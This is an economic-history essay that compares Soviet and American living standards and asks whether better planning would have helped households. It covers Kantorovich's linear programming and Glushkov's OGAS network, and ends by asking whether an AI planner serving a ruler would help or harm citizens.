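The same goods put the Soviet level at either 28 or 55 per cent of the American one. In roubles, an appliance is worth ten loaves, so the Americans' five extra appliances count for a great deal. In dollars, an appliance is worth only one and a half loaves. Because people tend to buy more of what is cheap at home, each country's basket usually looks better at the other country's prices. Economists often take the geometric mean of the two results:

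√(28 × 55) = 39 per cent

The mean is a compromise between the dollar and rouble comparisons and, unlike them, doesn't measure anything in particular. Harrison (2002), in *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, notes that critics attacked dollar comparisons for ignoring how hard it would have been for the Soviet Union to produce the American mix of goods. The rouble comparison is the better guide to that difficulty.

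### About a third of the American level

Gertrude Schroeder and Imogene Edwards used this method in a 1981 study for the CIA. They matched a few hundred Soviet goods and services with American ones, calculated a rouble–dollar price ratio for each category, and used the ratios to convert 1976 spending between the currencies. Soviet consumption per head was 28 per cent of the American level when measured in roubles and 43 per cent in dollars, with a geometric mean of 34 per cent.

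Soviet consumption relative to American consumption varied a lot by category. According to Birman (1989), in *Personal Consumption in the USSR and the USA*, Soviet consumption of soft goods, which include clothing and everything else except food and durables, was 32 per cent of the American level in roubles and 48 per cent in dollars. Food was above the average across categories, durable goods such as cars were far below it, and education came closest to the American level.

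That result partly reflects how Schroeder and Edwards measured education. Schooling had no shop prices to compare, so they relied heavily on inputs such as the number of teachers. By this measure, a country that employs twice as many teachers for the same children provides twice as much education, even if the children learn no more. The health care comparison has the same problem. Still, the Soviet state did employ many teachers, and planners could expand schools without using much steel.

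Schroeder and Edwards called the Soviet Union "the world's most underdeveloped developed country". Consumption per head was roughly half that of France and West Germany, two-thirds that of Japan and three-quarters that of Italy. The gap with the United States had narrowed in the 1960s but was widening again by the late 1970s. According to a Wilson Center conference report (1984), Schroeder also thought that Soviet households' spending patterns were closer to those of developing countries than to those of industrial ones.

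### Poorer than the neighbours

Schroeder and Edwards also found that consumers in most of Eastern Europe were better off than Soviet ones. Low productivity can't easily explain this, because Soviet output per head was higher. By Harrison's figures, it was 36 per cent of the American level in 1973, while the average for Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Yugoslavia was 31 per cent. But the Soviet Union invested 39 per cent of its output over the next fourteen years, while those five countries invested 30 per cent, and it also spent far more on arms.

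A Hungarian family could therefore live better than a Soviet one partly because its government took less from it. Czechoslovakia was much richer than Romania, so the Soviet Union probably didn't out-produce every country included in the Eastern European average. That average leaves out East Germany, which was also among the richest countries in the bloc. By the late 1980s about half of East German households had a car, compared with roughly one in seven Soviet families.

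### Growth since 1950

Soviet consumers were far behind those in the West, but most had seen their own lives improve. The Wilson Quarterly's *Soviet Life* (1985) reports that real consumption per head grew by 3.4 per cent a year from 1950, enough to triple it. The CIA figures that Harrison gives show that growth slowed.

| Growth in consumption per head, per cent a year | 1950–64 | 1964–73 | 1973–82 | 1982–87 |
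|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Food | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.1 | −1.8 |
| Soft goods | 5.3 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Durable goods | 10.5 | 10.0 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Household services | 4.6 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Education and health | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Total | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

Under Brezhnev, consumption per head rose by about 70 per cent, but three-quarters of the gain came before 1973. Food consumption fell in the 1980s, including by 7.7 per cent in 1986 alone. Meat consumption was still rising, so most of the drop was probably in vodka, which the CIA counted with food and which the anti-alcohol campaign had made much harder to buy.

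These growth rates are less controversial than the comparisons with America. Grigorii Khanin, a Soviet economist and one of the fiercest critics of official statistics, calculated that the Soviet economy grew by 3.8 per cent a year between 1950 and 1987. The CIA's figure was the same, although the two measured slightly different things. But Khanin estimated growth in the early 1980s at only 0.6 per cent a year, while the CIA estimated 1.8 per cent. The population was growing by almost 1 per cent a year, so output per head was still rising slowly according to the CIA's figures but had stopped rising according to Khanin's.

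### Refrigerators and cars

If the growth rates in the table are right, consumption of durable goods rose almost twentyfold between 1950 and 1987. This was possible because households started with so few. Official statistics show about 11 refrigerators for every 100 families in 1965 and about 90 in 1985. The Wilson Quarterly gives a lower figure of 65 per cent of households in 1981. Televisions spread just as quickly.

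Cars remained scarce in the Soviet Union. In 1985 there were about 15 for every 100 families, and a new one cost several years' average pay. Even families with the money had to join a waiting list, often at work, and could wait for years. East Germans had more cars but often waited longer. A wait of more than ten years was common for a new Trabant, the small car that most East Germans drove.

Ownership rates are a poor guide to how well people lived when buyers had to join a waiting list. When a Soviet car broke down, its owner had trouble finding parts and couldn't quickly buy another. Soviet families also had reason to keep an old refrigerator running long after an American family would have replaced it. Two countries could therefore have the same number of refrigerators per household even if households in one bought far more new ones and had far better ones in use.

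### Bad goods and empty shelves

Matching goods works only if they are alike. If a Soviet coat lasts two winters and the American coat matched with it lasts four, counting them as equal makes Soviet consumption of coats look twice as large as it should. Researchers can adjust for an obvious difference like this, but they have trouble measuring the effect of an ugly coat, a rude shop assistant or a shop that has only one size.

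Igor Birman, an émigré Soviet economist, thought the CIA study had made Soviet consumers look too well off. A few years before his book, he had said publicly that their consumption was only 20 to 25 per cent of the American level. He admitted that this had been intuition, but after working through the study category by category he believed he could defend it with figures. He called the study's material "priceless" and used it as the starting point for his own estimates. His upper figure is close to the 28 per cent that Schroeder and Edwards calculated in roubles, so the estimates differ less than his criticism suggests.

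According to Harrison, the wider criticism was that the CIA and Bergson, whose methods the agency had inherited, measured the quantity of goods rather than how much use people got from them, and relied too much on flawed Soviet statistics. Bergson acknowledged in *The USSR before the Fall* (Bergson, 1991) that such calculations are hard for any country and harder still for one as strange as the Soviet Union, but he still thought they were illuminating.

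Harrison argues in defence that the critics often had no better method. They discounted Soviet goods for quality and availability by different amounts, and supported their choices with personal experience and anecdotes. Many people also found a lower figure more believable simply because it was lower. He prefers to measure output and queues separately rather than combine every hardship into one number. That is reasonable for measuring output, but a comparison of living standards should also account for queues.

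### Putting a price on shortage

Collier (2005), in *The ‘Welfare Standard’ and Soviet Consumers*, found a way to include some of them. Western shoppers choose freely within their budgets, so their purchases reveal what they prefer at given prices. A Soviet shopper who wanted meat and couldn't find any might buy vodka instead, and the statistics would treat the vodka as what she preferred.

Collier asked how much of their money Soviet households would have given up for the right to buy whatever they liked at official prices. Shortages had distorted Soviet purchases, so he couldn't work out households' preferences from them. He instead estimated preferences from spending in the United States and eleven Western European countries in 1975, allowing for the fact that poorer people spend a larger share of their income on food. Then he calculated what people with those preferences would have bought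 with Soviet incomes at Soviet prices. The table compares some of his results with what Schroeder and Edwards had recorded for 1976, where spending includes free state services.

| Share of consumption spending, per cent | Recorded | Predicted without shortages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Food | 33 | 43 |
| Drinks | 13 | 6 |
| Clothing | 14 | 8 |
| Recreation | 5 | 8 |
| Education | 6 | 3 |
| Rent | 4 | 5 |
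| Furniture and appliances | 3 | 3 |

By this estimate, Soviet people would have spent much more on food and less than half as much on drink if they had been able to choose. The state also provided nearly twice as much education as they would have bought. Education was one of the categories in which the Soviet Union did best, and there planners had overruled consumers. They may have been right to do so, since parents may undervalue schooling.

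Collier found that shortages reduced Soviet households' purchasing power by about 12 per cent overall. He found smaller losses for Hungary, Poland, Romania and Yugoslavia in 1975. If the same 12 per cent reduction applied to everything Schroeder and Edwards measured, their estimate of Soviet consumption would fall from 34 to about 30 per cent of the American level.

The 12 per cent estimate of the loss could be too high, because Russians may have drunk more than Belgians by choice, in which case some of the extra vodka is not evidence of shortage. But two other weaknesses make the estimate too low. The method uses such broad categories that it counts decent boots the same as boots nobody would choose, so it shows Soviet people buying more clothes and shoes than they wanted, although they queued for hours for good ones. It also leaves out the time they spent queuing. The true loss could well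 be larger than 12 per cent.

Harrison cites a survey in which 41 per cent of people who had emigrated under Brezhnev said they had been dissatisfied with their standard of living in the Soviet Union. About 19 per cent of people in Western Europe said they were dissatisfied with their lives. Emigrants are hardly typical of the Soviet population and the questions weren't the same, but the difference is large.

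### From 12 to 57 per cent

Estimates of total income per head differ even more than those of consumption. Harrison collected sixteen for the 1980s, including these.

| Source | Year | Prices | Soviet income per head, per cent of American |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| CIA | 1989 | Dollars | 57 |
| Soviet statistical office | 1988 | Dollars | 55 |
| Penn World Table, earlier version | 1985 | International | 50 |
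| CIA | 1989 | Roubles | 34 |
| Penn World Table, later version | 1985 | International | 30 |
| Belkin, higher figure | 1987 | Roubles | 24 |
| Belkin, lower figure | 1987 | Roubles | 12 |

The choice of prices accounts for the whole difference between the CIA's two figures, as in the bread and appliances example. It can't explain why the Penn World Table, a database of incomes around the world, reduced its figure for the same year from 50 to 30 per cent. Harrison thinks most of the disagreement among non-Soviet estimates came from different allowances for quality and availability, which debate could not settle. He calls the range of estimates "somewhat discreditable" to his profession.

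The lowest figure, 12 per cent, is hard to believe. If Soviet income per head had been that small a share of the American level, and the military and investment had taken close to the shares of income that most researchers accept, households could not have bought the food and appliances they are known to have had. The highest figure, 57 per cent, depends on valuing Soviet factory goods at dollar prices that few Americans would have paid for them. For consumption, a quarter to a third of the American level seems the safest estimate.

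### Low output or a low share?

Soviet people consumed less than Americans because their country produced less per head and because households got a smaller share of what it produced. The two causes multiply:

consumption ratio = output ratio × share ratio

Schroeder and Edwards put Soviet consumption per head at 34 per cent of the American level. In the CIA's rouble accounts for 1970, Soviet households received 57 per cent of output. If the American share was about 70 per cent, counting public schools and hospitals, the Soviet share was 0.81 times the American one (57 ÷ 70), and Soviet output per head must have been about 42 per cent of the American level (34 ÷ 0.81). The results below show the effect of changing output per head and the household share one at a time.

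| | Soviet consumption, per cent of American |
|---|---:|
| Actual level | 34 |
| Soviet output, American share | 42 |
| American output, Soviet share | 81 |
| American output, American share | 100 |

Giving consumption a larger share of output would have closed 8 points of the 66-point gap, and raising output alone would have closed 47. Closing the other 11 would have required both changes. A logarithmic split, which divides the whole gap without favouring either cause, attributes 80 per cent of it (ln 0.42 ÷ ln 0.34) to low output and 20 per cent to the low share.

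How much of the consumption gap with America low output explains depends on the estimate of Soviet output. In Harrison's main series, Soviet output per head in 1976 was 38 per cent of the American level, which would make low output responsible for 90 per cent of the gap. If the right figure was 50 per cent, low output explains 64 per cent of the gap. Some evidence supports the 50 per cent estimate. At international prices investment took 39 per cent of Soviet output, and with defence at around 15 per cent that left households less than half, well below the 57 per cent in the rouble accounts. Low output therefore probably explains between two-thirds and four-fifths of the gap with America. The share of output going to households mattered much more in the gap with Eastern Europe, where output was similar.

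Low output does not by itself show bad planning, though, because the Soviet Union began planning with only a fifth of America's output per head. By 1964 it had reached 35 per cent. Allen's favourable view of Soviet growth rests on the years before about 1970, after which the country stopped catching up. In 1982 its output per head was still only 36 per cent of the American level, and it had fallen from 49 to 45 per cent of the Western European level.

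Vinokurov and Guryanov (2025), in *Macroeconomic consequences of Khrushchev’s economic reforms*, date the trouble earlier, to 1963. They used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to match the Soviet Union's path before the change under study. From 1963 Soviet output per head fell persistently behind its long-term trend, by 12.2 per cent in their preferred estimate. If output was that far below its potential, making up the loss would have raised household consumption from 34 to about 39 per cent of the American level, assuming households kept the same share of output. But 1963 was also a drought year, and the method can't easily show which of Khrushchev's policies caused the break, if any did.

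The household share was low partly because productivity was poor. Between 1973 and 1987, by Harrison's figures, the Soviet Union invested 39 per cent of its output, and output per head grew by 1.0 per cent a year. Seven market economies in East Asia, including South Korea and Taiwan, invested 25 per cent and grew by 5.1 per cent. They were poorer at the start and could copy technology from richer countries, so the Soviet Union might not have matched them. Even so, Soviet households gave up a great deal of consumption for investment that did little to raise their incomes later.

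## 1939 to 1991: would better planning have served Soviet households?

Some Soviet mathematicians believed that factories could produce noticeably more from the same machines, materials and workers if planners calculated their orders properly. By 1939 Leonid Kantorovich, of Leningrad State University, had found a way to calculate them. Households would gain only if the rulers let them have some of the extra output.

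### Kantorovich and the machines

A laboratory in the plywood industry had asked Kantorovich how to divide several kinds of wood among its machines. He realised that many production problems had the same mathematical form, in which the planner wants the most output from limited machines, materials and time. His solution was an early version of linear programming, called "linear" because doubling an activity doubles both its inputs and its output.

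Kantorovich's 1939 report, published in English as *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (1960), illustrates the problem using a workshop that makes an item from two parts. Each machine can make either part.

| Daily output per machine | First part | Second part |
|---|---:|---:|
| Milling machine (three) | 10 | 20 |
| Turret lathe (three) | 20 | 30 |
| Automatic lathe (one) | 30 | 80 |

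If every machine makes equal numbers of both parts, the workshop completes 77 items a day. But each first part made on the automatic lathe means 2.7 fewer second parts, compared with 1.5 fewer on a turret lathe. The turret lathes should therefore make only first parts and the automatic lathe only second parts, while the milling machines make enough of each to keep the totals equal. This raises output to 86 items a day without new equipment.

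A good foreman could work this out for seven machines, but the plywood problem had eight machines and five kinds of wood. Kantorovich's method gave each product a number, which he called a resolving multiplier, for its value relative to the others. Each machine then made whatever was worth most at those values. This raised plywood output by 5 per cent. In another example, three excavators finished a job in 282 hours instead of 322. The slower arrangement also kept every machine busy and met the official norms, so the waste wouldn't have shown up in the usual indicators.

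These gains depended on accurate information. If the turret lathe operators claim that each machine can make only 15 first parts a day instead of 20, the best plan based on their figures produces 76 items, fewer than the workshop could have made by just dividing each machine's time. The operators get an easier day, and no one could tell from the calculation that they had lied.

### What should the plan maximise?

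In the plywood problem, the state had already fixed the proportions of the five products, and Kantorovich looked for the largest output in those proportions. He thought the method suited the Soviet economy better than a capitalist one because Soviet factories had to produce the mix in the plan, not whatever was most profitable. Linear programming could increase the output of a given mix of goods, but someone still had to decide what that mix should be.

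Planning the whole country this way required an objective for the whole country. In the 1960s a group of economists and mathematicians, many of them at the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow, developed a theory of "optimal planning". They argued that the plan should satisfy society's needs as fully as possible. Some wanted to express this as a utility function, a formula that scores every combination of consumer goods. In theory, this would have put households first. But the scores could have been based on what people bought, experts' ideas of a good diet or the leaders' own judgement, and the group never agreed on which to use.

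In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Mathematics in Economics*, Kantorovich (1975) acknowledged that economists could describe production better than consumers' preferences, which made it hard to choose an objective. As one compromise, he suggested optimising industry mathematically and leaving consumption to "traditional expert methods". That would have improved production, but planners would still have decided what households got according to their own preferences.

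In *Mathematical Economics in the Soviet Union*, Katsenelinboigen (1986) draws on fifteen years' work in the field. He explains that mathematics appealed to Soviet leaders because they thought it could improve the economy without reducing their power, whereas markets threatened their control over appointments. The leaders paid for research institutes and computer centres, but Gosplan was hostile to mathematical methods. It set up a department for them in the early 1960s under pressure from above, and merged it into another about ten years later.

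Katsenelinboigen thinks mathematical planning methods had little effect on the economy. Kantorovich could point to some successes, such as long-term plans for individual industries, but he too admitted that nobody had found an effective way to use the methods for national planning. Local managers were still held to actual prices and targets, not the values the calculations produced.

Critics in the 1960s called the project an attempt to build a "golden cage". Katsenelinboigen partly agreed. He thought better calculation would have helped if poor coordination had been the main problem and the leaders had meant well, but that it mattered more to have some way of restraining leaders with bad intentions.

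### Glushkov's computer network

Viktor Glushkov, the head of a computing institute in Kyiv, wanted to improve planners' information as well as their calculations. In the early 1960s he proposed a national computer network, later known as OGAS. A main centre in Moscow would connect to regional centres in large cities, which would connect to thousands of factories and offices. Planners could then see stocks and deliveries as they changed instead of waiting for paper reports.

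Glushkov also wanted to replace cash with electronic payments. This could have made illegal trade much harder to hide, but he dropped the idea early on after a senior scientist told him it would be too controversial.

The Politburo considered the network in October 1970. Glushkov put its cost at about 20 billion roubles over fifteen years and promised much larger savings. By Glushkov's account, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, suggested starting with something simpler, such as the computers he had seen controlling lights and music for hens on a poultry farm. The Politburo approved separate computer systems for ministries and enterprises but not the full network. The historian Benjamin Peters blames rivalry between government agencies, which didn't want to share control of the network or the information on it.

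OGAS might have reduced some waste, since a planner who knew about spare steel in one factory could have sent it to another. But factory managers would still have supplied the data, and they would have had the same reasons to falsify it as when they reported to officials. Even if the data had been perfect, the leaders would still have decided what to do with the steel.

### A better plan for guns

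An invented economy shows how much depends on that decision. It has 100 units of steel and 80 of labour. A gun takes 2 units of steel and 1 of labour, and a household good takes 1 of each. The ruler values a gun three times as much as a household good, but he must supply at least 30 household goods. If G is the number of guns and H the number of household goods, the planner has to

maximise 3G + H

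subject to

2G + H ≤ 100 (steel)

G + H ≤ 80 (labour)

H ≥ 30 (household minimum)

Thirty household goods use 30 units of steel, and the other 70 are enough for 35 guns. This leaves 15 units of labour idle, but using them to make more household goods would take steel from guns. Each extra household good would mean giving up half a gun, which the ruler values as much as 1.5 household goods.

Now suppose better planning reduces the amount of steel scrapped, so that 120 units are available. The ruler gets 45 guns, but households still get 30 goods and so gain nothing from the improvement.

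The table adds a ruler who values a gun at only 1.5 household goods.

| Value of a gun, in household goods | Steel | Guns | Household goods |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 100 | 35 | 30 |
| 3 | 120 | 45 | 30 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| 1.5 | 120 | 40 | 40 |

With 100 units of steel, households get twice as much under this milder ruler, although the resources and the method are the same. But they lose a third of their goods when steel becomes more plentiful. The ruler was already using all the available labour, so he can turn the extra steel into guns only by moving workers out of household production. Extra labour would have given households more goods, because household goods need less steel per worker.

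Kantorovich later called his multipliers "objectively determined valuations", and Western economists call them shadow prices. They measure how much one more unit of something would add to the planner's objective. In the economy with 100 units of steel, an extra unit of labour is worth nothing to the first ruler and half a household good to the second. These values are objective only in that they follow from the ruler's aims and the available resources.

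### When the ruler needs people to work

The household minimum in this example is fixed, but a ruler who needs people's effort may have reason to give them more. In Gregory and Harrison's surplus model, workers put in more effort as they consume more, until they reach the fair wage. In the earlier invented case, output was 60 × E, where E is effort, and the ruler did best by paying workers 32.5.

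Suppose better planning raises output per unit of effort from 60 to some higher number, A. Workers' response to pay stays the same, so the ruler's best choice is

pay = 10 + A² ÷ 160, up to the fair wage of 50

| Output per unit of effort | Workers' pay | Total output | Ruler's surplus |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 | 32.5 | 45.0 | 12.5 |
| 72 | 42.4 | 64.8 | 22.4 |
| 80 | 50.0 | 80.0 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 |

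At first, workers get exactly half of the extra output, for the same selfish reason that the ruler paid skilled workers in the closed cities well. Once pay reaches 50, workers are already doing all they can, and the ruler keeps all further gains.

This result depends on the kind of improvement. If the planner finds 10 units of goods forgotten in a warehouse, workers' effort is worth no more than before, so the ruler keeps paying 32.5 and takes all 10 units. The extra steel in the gun example benefited only the ruler for a similar reason.

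The fair wage could also change. Gregory and Harrison think it might rise if workers heard about economic successes and concluded that they were being cheated. If it rose to 60 in the last row of the table, and effort increased more gradually up to that wage, the ruler would do best by paying 60. But a planner who could supervise workers more closely might help the ruler get the same effort for lower pay. If that lowered both the reservation wage and the fair wage by 10, workers in the second row would get 32.4, almost exactly what they had before planning improved.

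### What kind of dictator?

The economist Mancur Olson compared such a ruler to a "stationary bandit". A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, while one who settles in a village and expects to rob it every year leaves the farmers enough to plant the next crop. He may build a road if it increases what he can take. But he stops sharing when sharing no longer adds to his take, as the ruler in the surplus model does at the fair wage.

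Gregory (2003), in *Bergson's Basic Hypothesis and the Soviet Archives*, describes four types of dictator, including Olson's. Their aims suggest that they would use any extra output differently.

| Type | Aim | Likely use of extra output |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific planner | The best results for society, as experts see them | Whatever the experts think people need |
| Stationary bandit | Long-term growth and industrial strength | Investment, and enough consumption to keep people working |
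| Selfish dictator | Political power | Gifts to people whose loyalty he wants |
| Referee | Settling disputes between powerful groups | Whatever the strongest ministries and regions demand |

Stalin sometimes acted like a stationary bandit, for example when he accused ministers of putting their own ministries before the state. At other times he favoured his political allies. In 1931–32 he angrily ordered grain for his native Georgia when it was close to hunger, while officials elsewhere treated "feigning hunger" as a crime against the revolution. He also had to referee disputes, such as one between Kazakhstan and Western Siberia over eight state farms. There is least evidence that he acted as a scientific planner. The Politburo spent hours on details that had little effect, and approved many investment projects without knowing what they would cost.

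A selfish dictator might not even want an optimal plan. Gregory points out that if a rule decides who gets something valuable, the official handing it out has less power. For example, a minister whose trucks were allocated by formula would not owe anyone a favour for them.

The political economist Ronald Wintrobe distinguished rulers who want only enough power to stay in office and enjoy its benefits from totalitarian rulers, who want as much power as possible. In his theory, a stronger economy makes people more loyal. The first kind of ruler can then relax repression and stay in office, while a totalitarian ruler uses the extra loyalty to tighten his control. On this view, better planning could have given Soviet citizens more food while also allowing their rulers to restrict their freedom further.

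A ruler could also use better planning for repression. *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2006) models a dictator who removes opponents when he thinks their share of the population threatens his rule. Stalin's police had numerical targets for this, much as factories had for output. In early 1930 the plan was to send 60,000 supposedly dangerous peasants to camps or execute them, and by May the total had reached 65,000.

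In the model, the ruler's ability to identify his enemies matters. If only one in ten people arrested is a real opponent, the police have to arrest 1,000 people to remove 100 opponents. If half are, they have to arrest 200. Better information could therefore spare many people whom the ruler had no reason to fear, but it would also make opposition more dangerous and repression easier.

### What people got from a leaky system

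Soviet citizens could sometimes get around the ruler's priorities because officials controlled the economy badly. They did this through the second economy, which included legal private plots, repair work, smuggling and goods stolen from the state. Gregory Grossman estimated from interviews with emigrants that townspeople in the late 1970s got about 30 per cent of their income from private sources. Byung-Yeon Kim used official budget surveys to estimate a share of about 16 per cent for Soviet households from 1969 to 1990. The emigrants weren't typical of the population, but families had good reason to hide illegal income from government surveyors, so the true share may well lie between the two figures.

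Not all of this made households better off as a group. A tailor who sewed coats in the evenings added to what people could buy, but a shop assistant who kept meat under the counter for customers who paid extra only took it from other customers. Kim found that Soviet firms also used informal deals to get goods that planners had meant for the shops. Weak control could therefore take supplies from households as well.

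Theft from the state moved resources more directly to households. In the 1970s the newspaper *Izvestia* reported that over a third of private motorists ran their cars on state petrol. Under a 1947 decree, stealing state property had carried a minimum sentence of five to seven years' imprisonment. Gregory and Harrison report that courts and tribunals passed 35.8 million criminal sentences between 1940 and mid-1955, most of them for workplace offences or theft of public property. That total is better evidence of how harshly the state protected its property than of how much people stole.

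Harrison uses a simple model to explain why someone would steal from the state despite the danger of losing her job. She obeys if

w ÷ (1 − δ) > p × q

Here w is her wage, δ is how much she values the next period compared with this one, q is what she could gain from a private deal, and p is the chance that her partners will keep their side of it. If her wage is 10 and δ is 0.5, a lifetime of obedience is worth 20. A deal worth 50 isn't tempting if it has a 30 per cent chance of success, because its expected value is only 15. If she trusts her partners enough to put the chance at 50 per cent, the deal's expected value rises to 25 and she steals.

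Many of these deals arose from mistakes in the plan, such as a factory with spare leather in a town without shoes. A planner who corrected the mistake would also end the deal. Households would lose little if he sent the leather to a shoe factory, because they could then buy the shoes legally, but if he sent it to the army, they would lose the illegal shoes and get nothing in return.

Better records would also make theft easier to catch. Harrison points out that a ruler has to compare the cost of monitoring with what he would lose without it. Suppose households steal 6 units a year and stopping them would use up 8. The ruler does better to leave them alone. If computers reduce the amount needed to 4, he gains 2 units by stopping the theft, while households lose 6. The system is now more efficient by the ruler's standard, but the country has 4 fewer units to use.

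Slack at work was another benefit that official income figures missed. From 1967 a chemical plant at Shchekino, south of Moscow, could keep its wage budget when it cut staff and share some of the savings among the remaining workers. By the mid-1970s it had cut about 1,500 workers, roughly a fifth of the total, and more than doubled its output. New equipment explains some of this, but the plant had clearly employed more people than it needed. Officials later took some of the wage savings, which gave workers elsewhere less reason to copy the scheme.

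People also used slack time to cope with shortages. When Yuri Andropov became leader in 1982, the police began checking shops and bathhouses for people who should have been at work. An hour away from the factory was worth less to a worker if she had to spend it queuing for sausage. Harrison thinks the discipline campaign of the mid-1980s probably increased effort, but without more goods in the shops, people kept at work for longer would have had to do the same queuing in their own time.

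### Who would have kept the gains?

Bad planning usually harmed households more than it helped them. It left them with long queues, spoiled food and shoes nobody wanted, and most of this waste didn't help the army either. Private traders could relieve some shortages, such as a lack of boots, but they couldn't build sewers or replace a lost harvest.

Yet cutting even obvious waste wouldn't necessarily have improved people's lives. From the 1960s planners diverted water from the two rivers that fed the Aral Sea, in Central Asia, to grow more cotton. By 1990 the sea had lost almost half its area, and its fishing industry had collapsed. Much of the diverted water leaked from the canals. With better canals, planners could have grown the same amount of cotton and left more water for the sea, or taken just as much water and grown more cotton. Officials had expected the sea to shrink and thought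 the cotton was worth it, so the second seems at least as likely.

How Soviet rulers used growth is the clearest guide to how they would have used the gains from better planning. Output doubled between 1928 and 1937, but consumption per head fell. In the three and a half decades after 1950, consumption per head roughly tripled, even though the military kept a large share of output. Households would therefore probably have gained much more from better planning under Khrushchev or Brezhnev than under Stalin.

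Suppose better planning had raised national output by 5 per cent around 1980, the same gain that Kantorovich's method achieved in plywood production. If households had kept the same share of output, their consumption would have risen by 5 per cent. If the whole gain had gone to the armed forces, the military budget would have grown by about a third. If better planning had let the state shut down a third of the second economy, households could have lost about 5 per cent of their income even on Kim's lower estimate, enough to cancel their share of the gain.

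## 2023 to 2026: would an efficient AI planner serving a ruler help or harm citizens?

An AI planner could correct Gosplan's mistakes, and it might also replace most workers, watch the population more closely and make the country many times richer. Each of these would change how much a ruler gains from keeping his people fed and housed.

### Can AI plan an economy?

In 1945 the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could never gather the knowledge they needed, because it was scattered among millions of people. A shoe shop manager, for example, might know which customers will take brown boots when the black ones run out. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning people use it but cannot write it down. In a market the manager does not have to explain it, because her orders help set the price of brown boots and factories respond to that price.

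In 2023 the economist Daron Acemoglu raised the possibility, in Project Syndicate's *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, that AI had weakened Hayek's case against central planning. Robson and Tosi reply in *AI and Political Economy* that a planner would have to follow the relevant thoughts of everyone in the world economy as they changed and predict what other AI systems would do, which they consider impossible. They may be right, but a planner doesn't have to match a market to do much better than Gosplan did with its paper accounts.

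Gmeiner and Harper concede more to the planners in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*. They think AI seriously undermines Hayek's argument but expect planning to fail anyway, largely because the data would be unreliable. Managers have a strong incentive to deceive the system when that is the only way to get extra steel.

The same problem comes up in *Max*, a thought experiment about a planner with unlimited computing power. Even this planner would struggle to run factories by telling them how much to make, because managers would still have their own interests. It would do better to leave markets in place and adjust their prices, taxing goods that harm other people and subsidising goods that help them. But a ruler could also subsidise steel for tanks and tax steel for refrigerators until factories chose to make tanks.

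Someone therefore has to tell the planner what to aim for. Samothrakis (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies*, writes Gosplan's material balances as an equation:

x = Ax + d

The total output of each product is x, A is a table of how much of each product is used up in making one unit of each product, and d is what remains for final uses such as tanks and refrigerators. Suppose an economy makes only steel, each tonne uses up 0.2 tonnes of steel, and the ruler wants 80 tonnes for tanks. The mills must then make 100 tonnes, since 100 = 0.2 × 100 + 80. A computer could solve this for millions of products, but somebody would have to choose d first.

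Samothrakis also objects that the method can't discover new products. A planner who worked until 2030 from the input-output tables of 2023 would at best produce "a perfect 2023 economy". This limitation matters less if AI systems can invent products themselves. Samothrakis, writing in 2023, thought AI was nowhere close to replacing human workers.

Gmeiner and Harper point out that an AI planner's success would depend on its goals, which political leaders would set. The possible goals they list include economic growth, full employment and "regime stability". If a ruler chose regime stability and the planner worked, better planning would make him harder to remove.

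### Fewer mistakes

An accurate planner would help citizens most where the ruler already shared their goals. In the famine of 1946–47, badly organised transport held up more than 800,000 tons of food that Stalin's government had ordered from a Chinese firm. That was enough to feed over 2 million people for a year, so better planning might have saved many lives without any change in the government's aims.

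Better planning would have helped less with the grain the government deliberately withheld. A planner serving Stalin could have given him a more exact estimate of how many people releasing the grain would save, and he might still have kept it.

A planner could also learn more about what people want. Gmeiner and Harper note that smartphones already record much about their users' preferences, far more than Gosplan could learn from a queue. If a planner used this information to replace unwanted boots with better ones made from the same leather, households would gain and the army would lose nothing. Collier's estimate that shortages cost Soviet households about 12 per cent of their purchasing power roughly indicates the possible gain. Some of that gain would have been expensive to provide, however, because it meant replacing cheap vodka with heavily subsidised food.

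A ruler might also get more honest advice from an AI planner. Soviet planners became cautious after the purge of 1929, but a ruler can't frighten software in the same way. He could still order engineers to change the software until it gave the answers he liked. Gmeiner and Harper add that much of the power over an AI-planned economy would pass to its programmers, because officials would depend on them to explain what the system was doing.

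Finally, a planner can do harm by following a badly written goal exactly. Gmeiner and Harper imagine a system that is told to trim excessive health spending and stops treating the old and the chronically ill. A ruler who valued these people would see this as a mistake and correct it, but one who cared only about output might let it continue.

### When machines do the work

In Gregory and Harrison's surplus model, the ruler lets people consume because he wants their effort. In the earlier invented case output was 60 × E, where E is effort, and he did best by paying workers 32.5.Suppose machines can now produce 100 units without any workers, and that they have taken over the most useful jobs, so that a unit of human effort adds only 20:

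output = 100 + 20 × E

If workers respond to pay as before, the ruler's best choice is now to pay them 12.5. The table compares this with a case in which the machines arrive but people's work keeps its value.

| | Output per unit of effort | Workers' pay | Effort | Total output | Ruler's surplus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No machines | 60 | 32.5 | 0.75 | 45 | 12.5 |
| Machines add 100, work keeps its value | 60 | 32.5 | 0.75 | 145 | 112.5 |
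| Machines add 100 and replace most work | 20 | 12.5 | 0.25 | 105 | 92.5 |

In the last row, the country produces more than twice as much as it did without machines, but workers have lost over 60 per cent of their pay. The ruler has the same motives as before, but he pays less because extra pay now brings him very little extra output, when it used to bring a lot. If the machines had instead made each worker more productive, he would have raised pay, as he did when better planning made effort more valuable.

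In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies and governments depend on people, and that this is partly why they serve people reasonably well. Workers have received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and states have needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, institutions lose a reason to look after people. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or anyone planning it.

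Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe a closely related problem in their online essay series The Intelligence Curse. They argue that governments and companies invest in people either because the investment pays or because people can threaten their power. A government builds schools partly because educated adults earn more and pay more tax. If AI replaces those adults' work, the government loses that financial reason to build schools.

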